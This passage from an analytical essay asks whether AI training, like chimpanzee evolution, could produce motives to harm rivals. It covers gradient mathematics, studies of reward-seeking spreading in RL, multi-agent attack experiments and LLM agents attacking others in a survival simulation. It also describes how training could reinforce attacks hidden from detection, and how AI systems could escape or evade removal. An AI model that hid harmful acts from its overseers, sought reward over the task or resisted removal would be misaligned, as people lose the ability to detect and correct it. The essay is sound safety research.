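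The approximation is good when ps is small. The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the trait, a measure of how much the animals differ. It is largest when half of them are ready attackers and zero when all or none are, in which case selection has no differences to act on.

The second term also matters if inheritance is imperfect. With p = 0.01 and s = 0.1, selection adds about 0.00099 to the share of ready attackers. If 1% of their offspring lacked the trait, the second term would subtract about 0.00011, roughly a ninth of the gain.

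### Rare behaviour under selection and in training

A very simple AI agent allows a direct comparison. It has two actions, attacking and leaving the other agent alone, and its policy depends on one adjustable number, θ. The usual way to turn such a number into a probability is the softmax function, which for two actions gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Here p is the probability of attacking. Let d be how much more reward the agent gets on average by attacking than by leaving the other agent alone. If θ rises by a small amount, p rises by p(1−p) times that amount, and the average reward rises by p(1−p)d times that amount. Gradient training moves θ in proportion to this slope, so a step of size η changes θ by ηp(1−p)d. The change in the probability of attacking is therefore

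Δp ≈ η[p(1−p)]²d

The factor p(1−p) appears twice, once because a rare action contributes little to the average reward and once because θ has little effect on p when p is near 0 or 1. The natural gradient, a method that the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari developed, removes one of the two factors. It measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes, instead of how much the parameters change. In this example, that means dividing the slope by p(1−p), which leaves

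Δp ≈ ηp(1−p)d

This update has the same form as natural selection, with ηd in place of s. If p = 0.01, s = d = 0.1 and η = 1, one generation of selection or one natural-gradient step raises the share of attacks by about 0.001, from 1% to 1.1%. A plain gradient step raises it by about 0.00001. The ratio between these increases grows as the behaviour becomes rarer, as the table shows for attacks with the same advantage.

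| Share of attacks at the start | Generations of selection until half are attacks | Natural-gradient steps | Plain gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 22 | 133 |
| 1% | 48 | 46 | 1,082 |
| 0.01% | 97 | 92 | about 100,000 |

When a behaviour starts at 0.01% instead of 1%, selection takes about twice as long to bring it to 50%, but plain gradient training takes more than 90 times as long. A useful but very rare urge to attack could therefore spread through an animal population yet hardly become more common during a training run of moderate length.

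Training can take far less time than natural selection even when it needs more steps. A chimpanzee generation lasts roughly 25 years, so 48 generations take about 1,200 years, while a computer might take a thousand gradient steps on a small agent in seconds. Developers also choose the learning rate η, and many use Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that takes larger steps for parameters whose slopes have recently been small. This partly makes up for the extra factor of p(1−p).

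Chance is another obstacle, because the formulas describe average changes, while an agent learns only from what it does. If it attacks 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of making no attack in 100 attempts at a task. If it attacks 0.01% of the time, it has a 90% chance of making no attack in 1,000 attempts. An action that the agent never tries earns no reward, so training can't reinforce it directly. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

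Natural selection is similarly limited to variants that already exist. Mutation supplies new ones, but even a helpful variant often disappears by chance while it is rare. A language model gets its variety partly from pretraining on text that describes almost everything people do to each other, including murder and war. It may therefore begin reinforcement learning with a small chance of trying strategies that an agent starting from random parameters would almost never find.

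### When two strategies work equally well

The extra factor also changes what happens when a lethal and a peaceful strategy bring the same reward. Natural selection doesn't change the ratio between two equally fit variants. If one starts out ten times as common as the other, then, apart from chance, it stays ten times as common while both replace some less successful variant.

Plain gradient training of a softmax policy tends to favour whichever strategy was more common at the start. Suppose an agent has a separate adjustable number for each of three strategies. It shares fruit 10% of the time, attacks 1% of the time and wanders the rest of the time. Sharing and attacking each earn a reward of 1, and wandering earns nothing. Each training step raises the number for each rewarded strategy in proportion to how often the agent uses it, so the number for sharing at first rises ten times as fast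 as the number for attacking. By the time wandering has fallen to 1%, the agent shares about 250 times as often as it attacks. If the starting rates of sharing and attacking were swapped, attacking would end up with the same lead.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns. The argument from evolution should therefore give more attention to the starting point than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. A model that starts out strongly inclined to cooperate may never develop an equally rewarding habit of attacking. But that initial inclination offers much less protection when attacking earns more than cooperating, because the larger reward can make up for attacking being less likely at the start.

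### A common form for learning and selection

The close match between selection and the natural gradient is not a coincidence. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a single equation that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of numbers, either the average traits of a population or the parameters of an AI model. The force f is how steeply performance rises with each number. The metric M is a matrix that rescales the step and can change its direction. The bias b covers changes that don't come directly from the force, such as the momentum that some algorithms carry over from earlier steps. The last term, ξ, is random noise.

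For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, which records how much each trait varies and how much the traits vary together. In Newton's method for finding the top of a hill, M comes from the hill's curvature. Plain gradient descent uses the same scale in every direction. The derivation starts from a population of varied individuals, but as they become more alike, the statistical slopes that describe selection approach ordinary gradients. The equation can therefore describe a single model as well as a population.

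M also covers how selection on one trait can change another that is genetically correlated with it, as may happen with reactive and proactive aggression. Something similar can happen in a neural network because many behaviours depend on the same parameters. If a developer rewards ruthless bargaining and the network uses the same parameters for bargaining and fighting, a training step that improves the bargaining may also make the network more likely to fight. The step could even increase a behaviour that the agent had never tried, which rewards can't reinforce directly. But it could just as well make fighting less likely, and we can't work out which from the mathematics without measuring the network.

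Frank says that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation is true of any group whose average changes, whatever the cause. If tall guests leave a party early, the average height in the room falls, and the equation describes this as exactly as it describes evolution. So a shared mathematical form helps us compare processes, but it can't by itself show that they will produce similar minds.

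### When mutation and selection approximate gradient descent

In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021), Stephen Whitelam and three colleagues considered a procedure that adds a small random number to every parameter of a neural network and then compares the new error with the old one. The procedure keeps the change if the error has not risen. If the error has risen by ΔU, the procedure keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is.

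About half of all very small changes point uphill, towards a larger error, and the procedure rejects more of them where the slope is steeper. The changes that remain therefore lean downhill. If σ is the typical size of the random numbers and ∇U is the slope of the error, the average change in the parameters per attempt is

−(βσ²/2)∇U

This is a gradient-descent step of size βσ²/2. Whitelam and his colleagues proved that the procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise when mutations are small enough, and that the noise averages out over many independent runs. They also found the correspondence in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

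The noise in the mutations is one reason this resemblance is limited. If the network has a million parameters and the procedure keeps only improvements, an accepted mutation moves the parameters a total distance of about 1,000σ, but on average only about 0.8σ of that is directly downhill. Gradient descent computes the downhill direction instead of guessing. This version of the procedure also takes steps of the same average size on gentle and steep slopes, whereas plain gradient descent takes larger steps where the slope is steeper. That difference is less important than the noise, because developers often adjust the size of their steps anyway.

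Whitelam's procedure is also a very simplified form of evolution. It changes one network at a time against a fixed measure of error. Real populations contain many different individuals that mix their genes and can split into separate species. As in the Hawk–Dove game, how much an individual gains by attacking also depends on what the others do. Training can involve the same dependence if several agents learn in the same environment, but a single model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text doesn't face opponents that adapt to it.

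Even a perfect equivalence between natural selection and gradient descent would concern only how each process optimises for a given measure of success. Gradient descent would reinforce an urge to attack if attacks led to higher scores, and suppress it if they led to lower ones. The mathematics therefore supports Premise 3 only in a conditional form, that training can favour harmful behaviour when it raises scores. It doesn't establish whether harming others raises scores in the tasks that developers actually use. Other objections rest on the fact that selection changes genes, whereas training changes the network itself.

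### Which traits spread during varied training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called trait selection decomposition. It breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait into separate training pressures and measures each one. The team wants to replace verbal arguments about why misaligned traits spread with quantities that other researchers can check. They tested the framework on several models and training methods.

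The framework predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing over more kinds of task, strategies that work across many tasks will become more common. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because an agent that works out how its grader will score it can use that knowledge on almost any task.

A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose training divides a fixed number of attempts equally among n tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets reinforcement from 1/n of the attempts. A general strategy is reinforced on every task, but reinforcement on one task carries over to another at only a fraction t of its strength. Its total reinforcement on any one task is therefore 1 + (n−1)t times that of the trick. With t = 0.2, the general strategy has an advantage of 2.8 to 1 with ten tasks and 20.8 to 1 with 100. These figures are invented and leave out how well each strategy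 works, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact value of t.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier work that van der Weij commented on in draft, presents the model with the closest connection to evolutionary theory. It compares the model's equations to replicator dynamics, the standard equations for how successful strategies spread in a population, which include the formula p(1−p)s. The model sorts an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. On a single task, reasoning about reward can come to dominate because it works better from the start, or because the agent gets better at it quickly.

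When an agent trains on many tasks, progress on one can carry over to others. In the model's simulations, reasoning about reward could start out rarer and still take over if the agent trained on enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed rose as the starting probability fell, following a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. These results assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

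*Physics of RL* calls several of its model's other assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the agent at all when it does think about reward. The paper proposes testing the model on small language models whose starting habits and skills researchers can set, because checking each assumption in an existing large training run would be hopelessly difficult. Evidence from real models is mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made versions of OpenAI's o3 more inclined to please their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

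The same reasoning about reward-seeking applies to an urge to disable competitors. If competitors appear in most training tasks and weakening them usually raises the score, variety in the tasks should help the urge spread beyond particular tasks. If competitors appear in only three tasks out of 100, the urge gets little reinforcement, and the other 97 may work against it by penalising wasted effort or damage. A developer could therefore learn more about the risk by counting the tasks in which harming another agent raises the score than by measuring the overall variety of the training tasks.

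## Where the comparison with training fails

A male chimpanzee can outdo his neighbours by having more offspring or by causing them to have fewer. Selection favours both, because it depends on how one animal's reproductive success compares with that of others. Killing a neighbour can achieve both if the killer's community then takes over the neighbour's land. In most AI training, a model can do better only by improving at its own task.

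### Training without rivals

Suppose N animals divide a fixed supply of food equally. If one kills another at no risk, his share rises from 1/N to 1/(N−1). That is a gain of 11% in a group of ten, but only 0.01% in a group of 10,000. The other survivors gain as much as he does, so killing benefits the killer more when his side can keep the gains for itself, as a chimpanzee community does when it takes land.

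In pretraining, a language model's error depends on the text and on its own predictions. Another model's failure does nothing to reduce it. Some later training does compare attempts with each other. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. The push that answer i receives is proportional to

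A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

where r_i is its score, r̄ is the group's average and s is the spread of the scores. In principle an answer could gain by pulling r̄ down, much as an animal can gain by harming its neighbours. But the model writes each answer separately, so no answer can affect another's score. That would change if a developer ran the attempts side by side in one environment, where an agent could delete another agent's files.

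Some critics go further and conclude that AI systems have no reason to want power at all. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. They noted that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate closely without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight. Intelligence is only a means to an end, they wrote, and AI systems never needed a survival instinct because natural selection didn't make them.

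The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar case a year earlier in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He argued that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is competitive. A designed system, he wrote, could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for humans. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his view that despots and serial killers result from natural selection on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one kind of primate.

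All three are right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a wish to dominate, but their argument rules out only one possible source of that wish. Pinker remarks that jet planes outfly eagles but don't seize cattle. Jets also fly without having evolved, so a trait that evolution gave to animals may have other sources too. Male and female elephants are both products of natural selection, but the males, who compete for mates, do most of the fighting. For an AI system, whether harming others raised its score in training should therefore matter more than whether it evolved.

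LeCun has since proposed that developers hardwire objectives such as submission to humans and empathy into AI systems, and he compares these objectives to the instinctive drives of animals, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*. If developers can build in such drives, they can presumably also build in dangerous ones by mistake.

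The usual reply to LeCun, Zador and Pinker is that an AI could harm people without any urge to dominate, because harm can serve almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whom Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine?*, expected AIs to try to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". A robot that keeps out of a truck's way while fetching coffee is a harmless example of self-preservation.

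Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because a system clever enough to take over the world would understand that people who ask it to control the water behind a dam don't want it to drown a town. But he overlooks his own distinction between thinking and wanting. A system can understand what people meant and still pursue something else. He also argues, more soundly, that engineers test a technology before they give it control of anything important, though how much this helps depends on the tests.

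The reply leaves open the danger that an AI would kill as a means to some other goal, but the case for that danger never depended on chimpanzees. The absence of rivals in training removes the main reason to expect training to produce a conditional urge to attack, or a wish for others to die, as evolution did.

### How genes and gradients reach behaviour

Natural selection shapes a chimpanzee's behaviour only indirectly. It changes which genes are common, and those genes affect how his brain grows and what he finds rewarding. He then learns from experience for years. If he turns out too reckless, selection doesn't correct his behaviour, but he leaves fewer young, and what he learned dies with him unless others have copied it.

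Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates the gap in speed between natural selection and learning within a lifetime. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that makes its safety training fail.) If a human brain makes two adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each step of natural selection. Gradient descent has no such gap, because it directly adjusts the network that acts.

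The AI researcher Steven Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code developers write, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. On this view, evolution had to build a brain that found raiding rewarding before any male could learn to raid, and a developer would have to supply an equivalent reward, deliberately or not.

LeCun's own design would build in drives that guide learning much as an animal's innate rewards do. Byrnes quotes it in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. One module would contain these hard-wired drives, which include curiosity, pleasure at seeing people happy and satisfaction at having a full energy supply. Wanting a full energy supply would give a robot something to compete for, even though the drives sound harmless.

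Pope uses the two levels to argue against the contraception example. Modern couples' brains have learned in the modern world since birth, so he counts ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. When a trained AI misbehaves in a new situation, by contrast, the same network has moved from one environment to another. This is a strong objection to using contraception as a forecast, but it weakens the precedent of killing much less, because a male chimpanzee who attacks a lone neighbour is probably doing what his ancestors did in similar conditions.

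Pope compares evolution to a car maker that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from the explosions, because they would never build cars that way. He cites a two-level training method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance, so developers have little reason to copy evolution's billion-to-one ratio between the two levels. The landmine comparison works well for leaps in ability, which Pope attributes to culture. Once people could pass on what they had learned, they stopped losing nearly all of it at death. But if the imbalance-of-power hypothesis is right, chimpanzees kill because harming rivals benefited the attackers. A training environment can also reward harming rivals, whether learning happens on one level or two.

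Training changes behaviour more directly than natural selection does, which affects how long a harmful urge might last. A developer who sees an agent attack can penalise the attack in the next training step, whereas selection against an overly violent male takes many generations. But gradient updates strengthen an attack that earns reward just as directly.

Pope describes how AI systems could acquire something like culture. Developers already train new models partly on text that older models have written or edited. He considers this riskier than improvements to the training algorithm, because its long-term effects are harder to predict. A hostile habit could pass from one model to the next this way even if training never rewarded it. He still thinks the risk is manageable, since training a model on some behaviour mainly produces more of that behaviour in similar circumstances.

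### Fitness and the developer's score

At any given time, selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. The writer Kaj Sotala argues that it is therefore misleading to describe fitness as evolution's objective, as people often do, as if it were the score in a training run.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. The breeder starts with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds from all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, which leaves 36, 36 and 8. If light moths carry two copies of a gene for lightness and intermediate moths carry one, that gene's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The gene has a higher fitness than the gene for darkness, but the breeder only wanted light moths and never tried to raise anything's fitness.

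In the wild, the favoured trait can change, even when that trait is killing. Some bacteria make a poison together with an antidote, and the poison kills competitors that lack the antidote. Once only immune bacteria remain, those that stop making the poison save energy and take over. Making the antidote then wastes energy too, and when enough bacteria have stopped making it, poisoners can spread again. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested three such strains of *E. coli*. On the surface of a plate, where bacteria compete mostly with their neighbours, all three survived. In a shaken flask, the poisoners wiped out the vulnerable strain and then lost to the resistant one.

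A developer can keep the score the same throughout a training run, and Sotala finds this somewhat reassuring. Selection pulled humans in many directions, yet they still care about most of the things it made their ancestors care about, including sex, children and status. He also points out that foragers limited their families through infanticide long before modern contraception. An AI trained steadily towards one aim might keep to it more reliably than humans have kept to theirs.

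Others in the same online discussion disagreed. One replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. The same critic noted that very few men try to father hundreds of children through sperm banks, although many could. Another thought it made no difference whether evolution had one objective or many, because the worry is about broad drives that lead to new actions when circumstances change. People have always feared disease, but only recently could they act on that fear by eradicating smallpox. Similarly, people who would once have raided an enemy's camp at night can now use missiles.

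The outcome of this argument hardly matters for the lethal precedent, because an urge to attack can spread while attacks improve fitness, even if fitness depends on something quite different a thousand generations later. The bacteria are more useful as a guide to what developers could do, since the poison disappeared from the flask once there was nothing left for it to kill. If a developer finds that attacks raise the score and removes that advantage, continued training should at least stop strengthening them.

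### Breeding and wild selection

A developer who decides what to score is more like a dog breeder than a force of nature. Boudry and Friederich make this comparison in reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition among AI developers meets Lewontin's three conditions and will therefore favour selfish, power-seeking systems. They reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions but has made many dogs meek, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to copy, change or discard.

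In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They think some research is gradually moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that humans chose the tests, which measure how well the agents fix bugs and solve programming problems.

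Müller and his co-authors also doubt that domestic animals are a reassuring comparison. Farmers select for traits that don't affect whether people can control the animal, such as fur colour and the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which may affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence, because a chess program computes only moves on a board and can't plan around the person who might switch it off. A better answer is that breeders have sometimes selected for controllability itself, as in the Novosibirsk fox experiment.

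Control over AI is also spread among many people, since anyone can modify a model whose parameters a company has published. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval crop and dog breeding, in which thousands of people selected for different things, and argues that this variety makes AI systems less likely to all become selfish. Both may be right. If each of 200 developers has an independent 1% chance of rewarding attacks on people, nearly all will avoid it, but the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

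### Fighting birds and fighting fish

Some breeders select for violence. Cockfighters breed from birds that win and that keep fighting when injured, a quality they call gameness. In Southeast Asia, people have long bred Siamese fighting fish from males that win staged contests. These animals are better evidence than pet dogs of what happens when a breeder rewards attacks.

The breeders largely got the persistent urge to attack that they selected for, but they didn't need animals that wanted their opponents dead. A male fighting fish will threaten his own reflection, so he seems to respond to the sight of a rival. A contest between two males can end when one gives up. Cocks often die in the pit, but people create the conditions that make their attacks deadly. Many cockfighters fasten sharp metal spurs or blades to the birds' legs, and the pit prevents a beaten bird from running away as a wild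 junglefowl could.

Breeders of Siamese fighting fish selected males that won fights, but in 2019 Andreia Ramos and David Gonçalves reported that females of a fighting strain were unusually aggressive too. In 2007 Peter Verbeek and colleagues compared wild males with males from a fighting strain and found that the size of the difference in aggression depended on the situation. A developer who rewards an AI system for attacks in one kind of task should therefore check how it behaves in other tasks, but shouldn't assume that it has become equally violent in all of them.

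Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication guarantees very little. Armed forces might select AI systems for how effectively they kill, and those systems would count as domesticated because people controlled their reproduction. Some dogs bred for aggression have attacked their owners. Breeders' good intentions protect only when the trait they select for matches those intentions. Breeders who selected the best-laying hens, for example, ended up with hens that bullied others.

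A score can fail to match because the developer doesn't see every attack. Suppose an undetected attack adds g to an agent's score, a detected one subtracts L, and the chance of detection is q. The attack raises the average score if

q < g / (g + L)

Suppose an undetected attack adds 1 to the model's score (g = 1) and a detected one subtracts 9 (L = 9). Attacks then raise the score on average whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. An open attack that the developer notices 90% of the time lowers the score by 8 on average, while a hidden one noticed 5% of the time raises it by 0.5. Training would therefore suppress open attacks and strengthen hidden ones, even though the developer meant to penalise both.

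Boudry and Friederich say that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. In this example, however, the agent can start without a hidden motive. If it occasionally tries hidden attacks, the scoring reinforces them. Boudry's stronger argument is that companies retrain models when they discover deception, which works against the deception they discover.

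If people lost control of AI systems, and the systems copied themselves and competed for computing power, they would have rivals, and the biggest difference between them and chimpanzees would disappear. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove such systems would favour the ones that evade removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that this could happen but expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails at people because they descend from animals that humans bred. AI systems that escaped human control would also start with traits from their training, though competition might erode them.

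*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. This is a reason to take precautions, but not evidence that lethal motives are likely.

### Human text as a starting point

A language model encounters stories about murder and laws against it during pretraining, before it receives any reward. Its training data includes war memoirs and crime novels, but also obituaries, sermons and criminal codes. The ancestors of chimpanzees had no such stories or laws. Evolution had to build an urge to attack from small inherited differences, whereas a model can imitate a murderer or a paramedic almost as soon as it can write a coherent story.

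Models have to understand concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in their development, which makes it more likely that those concepts will shape their motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* treats this as one of several important differences from natural selection, which could not give apes a ready-made concept of harmlessness and then reward them for acting on it. Understanding a concept doesn't guarantee that a model will be motivated by it, however, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest.

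A formula shows how much the starting point can matter. In reinforcement learning, many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained behaviour. With the usual form of the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

Here π₀(a) is the action's probability before reinforcement learning, r(a) is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model initially attacks once for every 1,000 times it cooperates. The table shows how often the best policy would attack if attacking scored higher.

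| Extra score for attacking | Attacks per 1,000 acts of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3β | 20 |
| 6.9β | about 1,000 |
| 10β | about 22,000 |

A stronger penalty raises the reward needed to overcome the initial restraint. Some developers omit the penalty when they train models to reason, which leaves only the slower effects of the starting point. If attacking and cooperating earned equal reward, the formula would preserve a violent habit from pretraining just as well as it preserves restraint.

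Boudry thinks that much apparent malice in language models comes from human text. Models learn to continue stories, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. He thinks it is premature to call this deception. He may be right about the cause, but a system that controls real equipment could hurt people while playing that role. Such harm would have a very different origin from a chimpanzee raid, because the model's training need not have rewarded killing.

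### Which differences matter most

These differences matter little for the weak conclusion that a process can produce a motive to kill without aiming at one, because one real case is enough to establish it. The conclusion would be limited to animals only if one of the differences showed that gradient training cannot produce such a motive, and none does. Pretraining makes the conclusion slightly easier to accept for AI, because a model could pick up a violent character from text that developers collected for other reasons.

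The strong conclusion, that ordinary training makes lethal motives likely, depends most on rivalry. If harming others brings no advantage in training, the comparison with chimpanzees is no reason to expect a motive to do it, however closely training resembles natural selection in other ways. Pretraining is the second most important factor, because a language model can learn both violence and restraint from it without being rewarded for either. A forecast based on animals therefore leaves out one of the main influences on the model.

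The developer's control over the score ranks third, because it helps only against rewards for harm that the developer notices and wants to remove. The direct effect of gradients on behaviour ranks fourth, because it speeds up the learning of harmful and harmless habits alike. The changing nature of fitness ranks last, because selection could still produce an urge to kill if killing increased fitness for long enough.

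## Artificial agents trained to compete for resources

Most AI systems are trained without rivals, but some researchers train or evolve agents in a shared world with limited food and allow them to attack each other. These worlds are the closest artificial counterpart to the border between chimpanzee territories, because an agent that removes a competitor can take the food the competitor would have eaten.

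### The Gathering game

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two agents in a small grid world where apples grow. An agent earns one point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Hits earn no points, so an agent's only reason to shoot is to have the apples to itself.

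The agents learn by deep Q-learning. Each has its own neural network, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training adjusts the estimates with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ it could take next. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ, normally 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

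Hitting a rival brings no immediate reward. But an agent that has removed its rival then picks more apples, which raises the value it estimates for situations without the rival. Later updates pass that value back to the shot that removed the rival.

Leibo and his co-authors trained agents for 40 million steps in each of many settings, varying how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. They measured how often agents fired while both agents were in play, and reported the rates only in plots. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less so when apples were plentiful or the rival soon returned. These differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

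A calculation with invented figures shows why scarcity matters. Suppose an agent can pick at most 0.2 apples per step, and two agents share the supply equally. Hitting the rival takes five steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, and removes the rival for 25 steps.

| Apples growing per step | Apples per step when sharing | Apples per step when alone | Net gain from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
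| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.5 |
| 0.4 or more | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.0 |

When there are enough apples for both agents to pick as fast as they can, removing the rival gains the attacker nothing and wastes five steps. Whether an attack benefits the attacker depends on the conditions, as in the payoff model for chimpanzees.

An agent may also attack because its rival does. When Leibo and colleagues matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones, most of the conflicts they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has language models write the agents' policies, also uses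 Gathering as a test and notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the total reward.

### Larger networks and more patient agents

Agents with larger networks attacked more often in Gathering. Leibo and his co-authors think this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by when one catches it. Larger networks made these agents cooperate more, because coordinating the hunt was the harder skill. So a larger network seems to help agents learn whichever strategy is harder, rather than make them more violent in general.

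More patient agents also attacked more, since a hit brings its benefit only later. An apple 25 steps away counts for 0.78 of an immediate one if the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only 0.07 if γ is 0.9. A larger store of past experience reduced aggression, probably because the extra practice helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim.

### Evolved fighters

Simulated evolution can also produce attacks. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (Yaeger, 1994) describes a flat world of organisms with simple colour vision and brains of up to about 200 neurons. The organisms can eat, mate, fight, move, turn, change their field of view and light up part of their bodies. Genes determine each organism's size, strength and brain structure. Fighting uses energy and reduces the victim's health, and a dead organism becomes food.

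At first, the program could breed organisms according to a score that rewarded eating, mating, moving and living a full life, but not fighting. Once a population could sustain itself by mating, the score no longer mattered and only survival and reproduction counted.

Yaeger called one of the populations that emerged the "indolent cannibals". They hardly moved from where they were born, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate each other. Such populations still evolved when Yaeger stopped dead organisms from turning into food, so killing for food does not seem to have been the reason they evolved. He concluded that their main advantage was having mates close by. In his captions for *Polyworld Movies*, he suggests that laziness about mating describes them better than cannibalism does.

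The killing may therefore have been a by-product of crowding. It might also have helped the killers. PolyWorld limits the number of organisms, and mating can fail when the world is full, so a death makes room for a birth. Comparing worlds with and without fighting would help separate these explanations.

Another PolyWorld population, the "dervishes", lived in a world with deadly edges. Their rapid turning kept them away from the edges but let them cover enough ground to find food and each other. Fighting rose and fell in waves that spread through the population, and neighbours tended to adopt similar levels of aggression. In some other worlds, organisms responded to attacks by running away or fighting back.

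Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, ran a similar experiment with populations of over 60,000. Their agents had no reward function, and parents passed on slightly mutated copies of their neural networks. An agent that killed another could eat the resources its victim left behind. Agents that could see their surroundings attacked less often than blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks killed. The pattern was clearer in larger worlds.

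Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation. But sight also keeps an agent from attacking empty ground, which would raise its kill rate even if the agent never hunted others. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently when they crowded together. The agents have no memory, so they can't attack as part of a plan they made earlier.

### Language models in a survival simulation

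Language models can kill other agents in a simulated world without having been trained in it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for resources. Agents use energy at every step and die when it runs out. The prompt didn't give them a goal or tell them to survive, but it told them they could kill nearby agents to get their energy.

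In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so an attacker could roughly double its remaining time but couldn't save itself. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence to tell the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attack rate, standard prompt | Attack rate, with the game sentence |
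|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| The other three OpenAI models and both Claude models | 0% | 0% |

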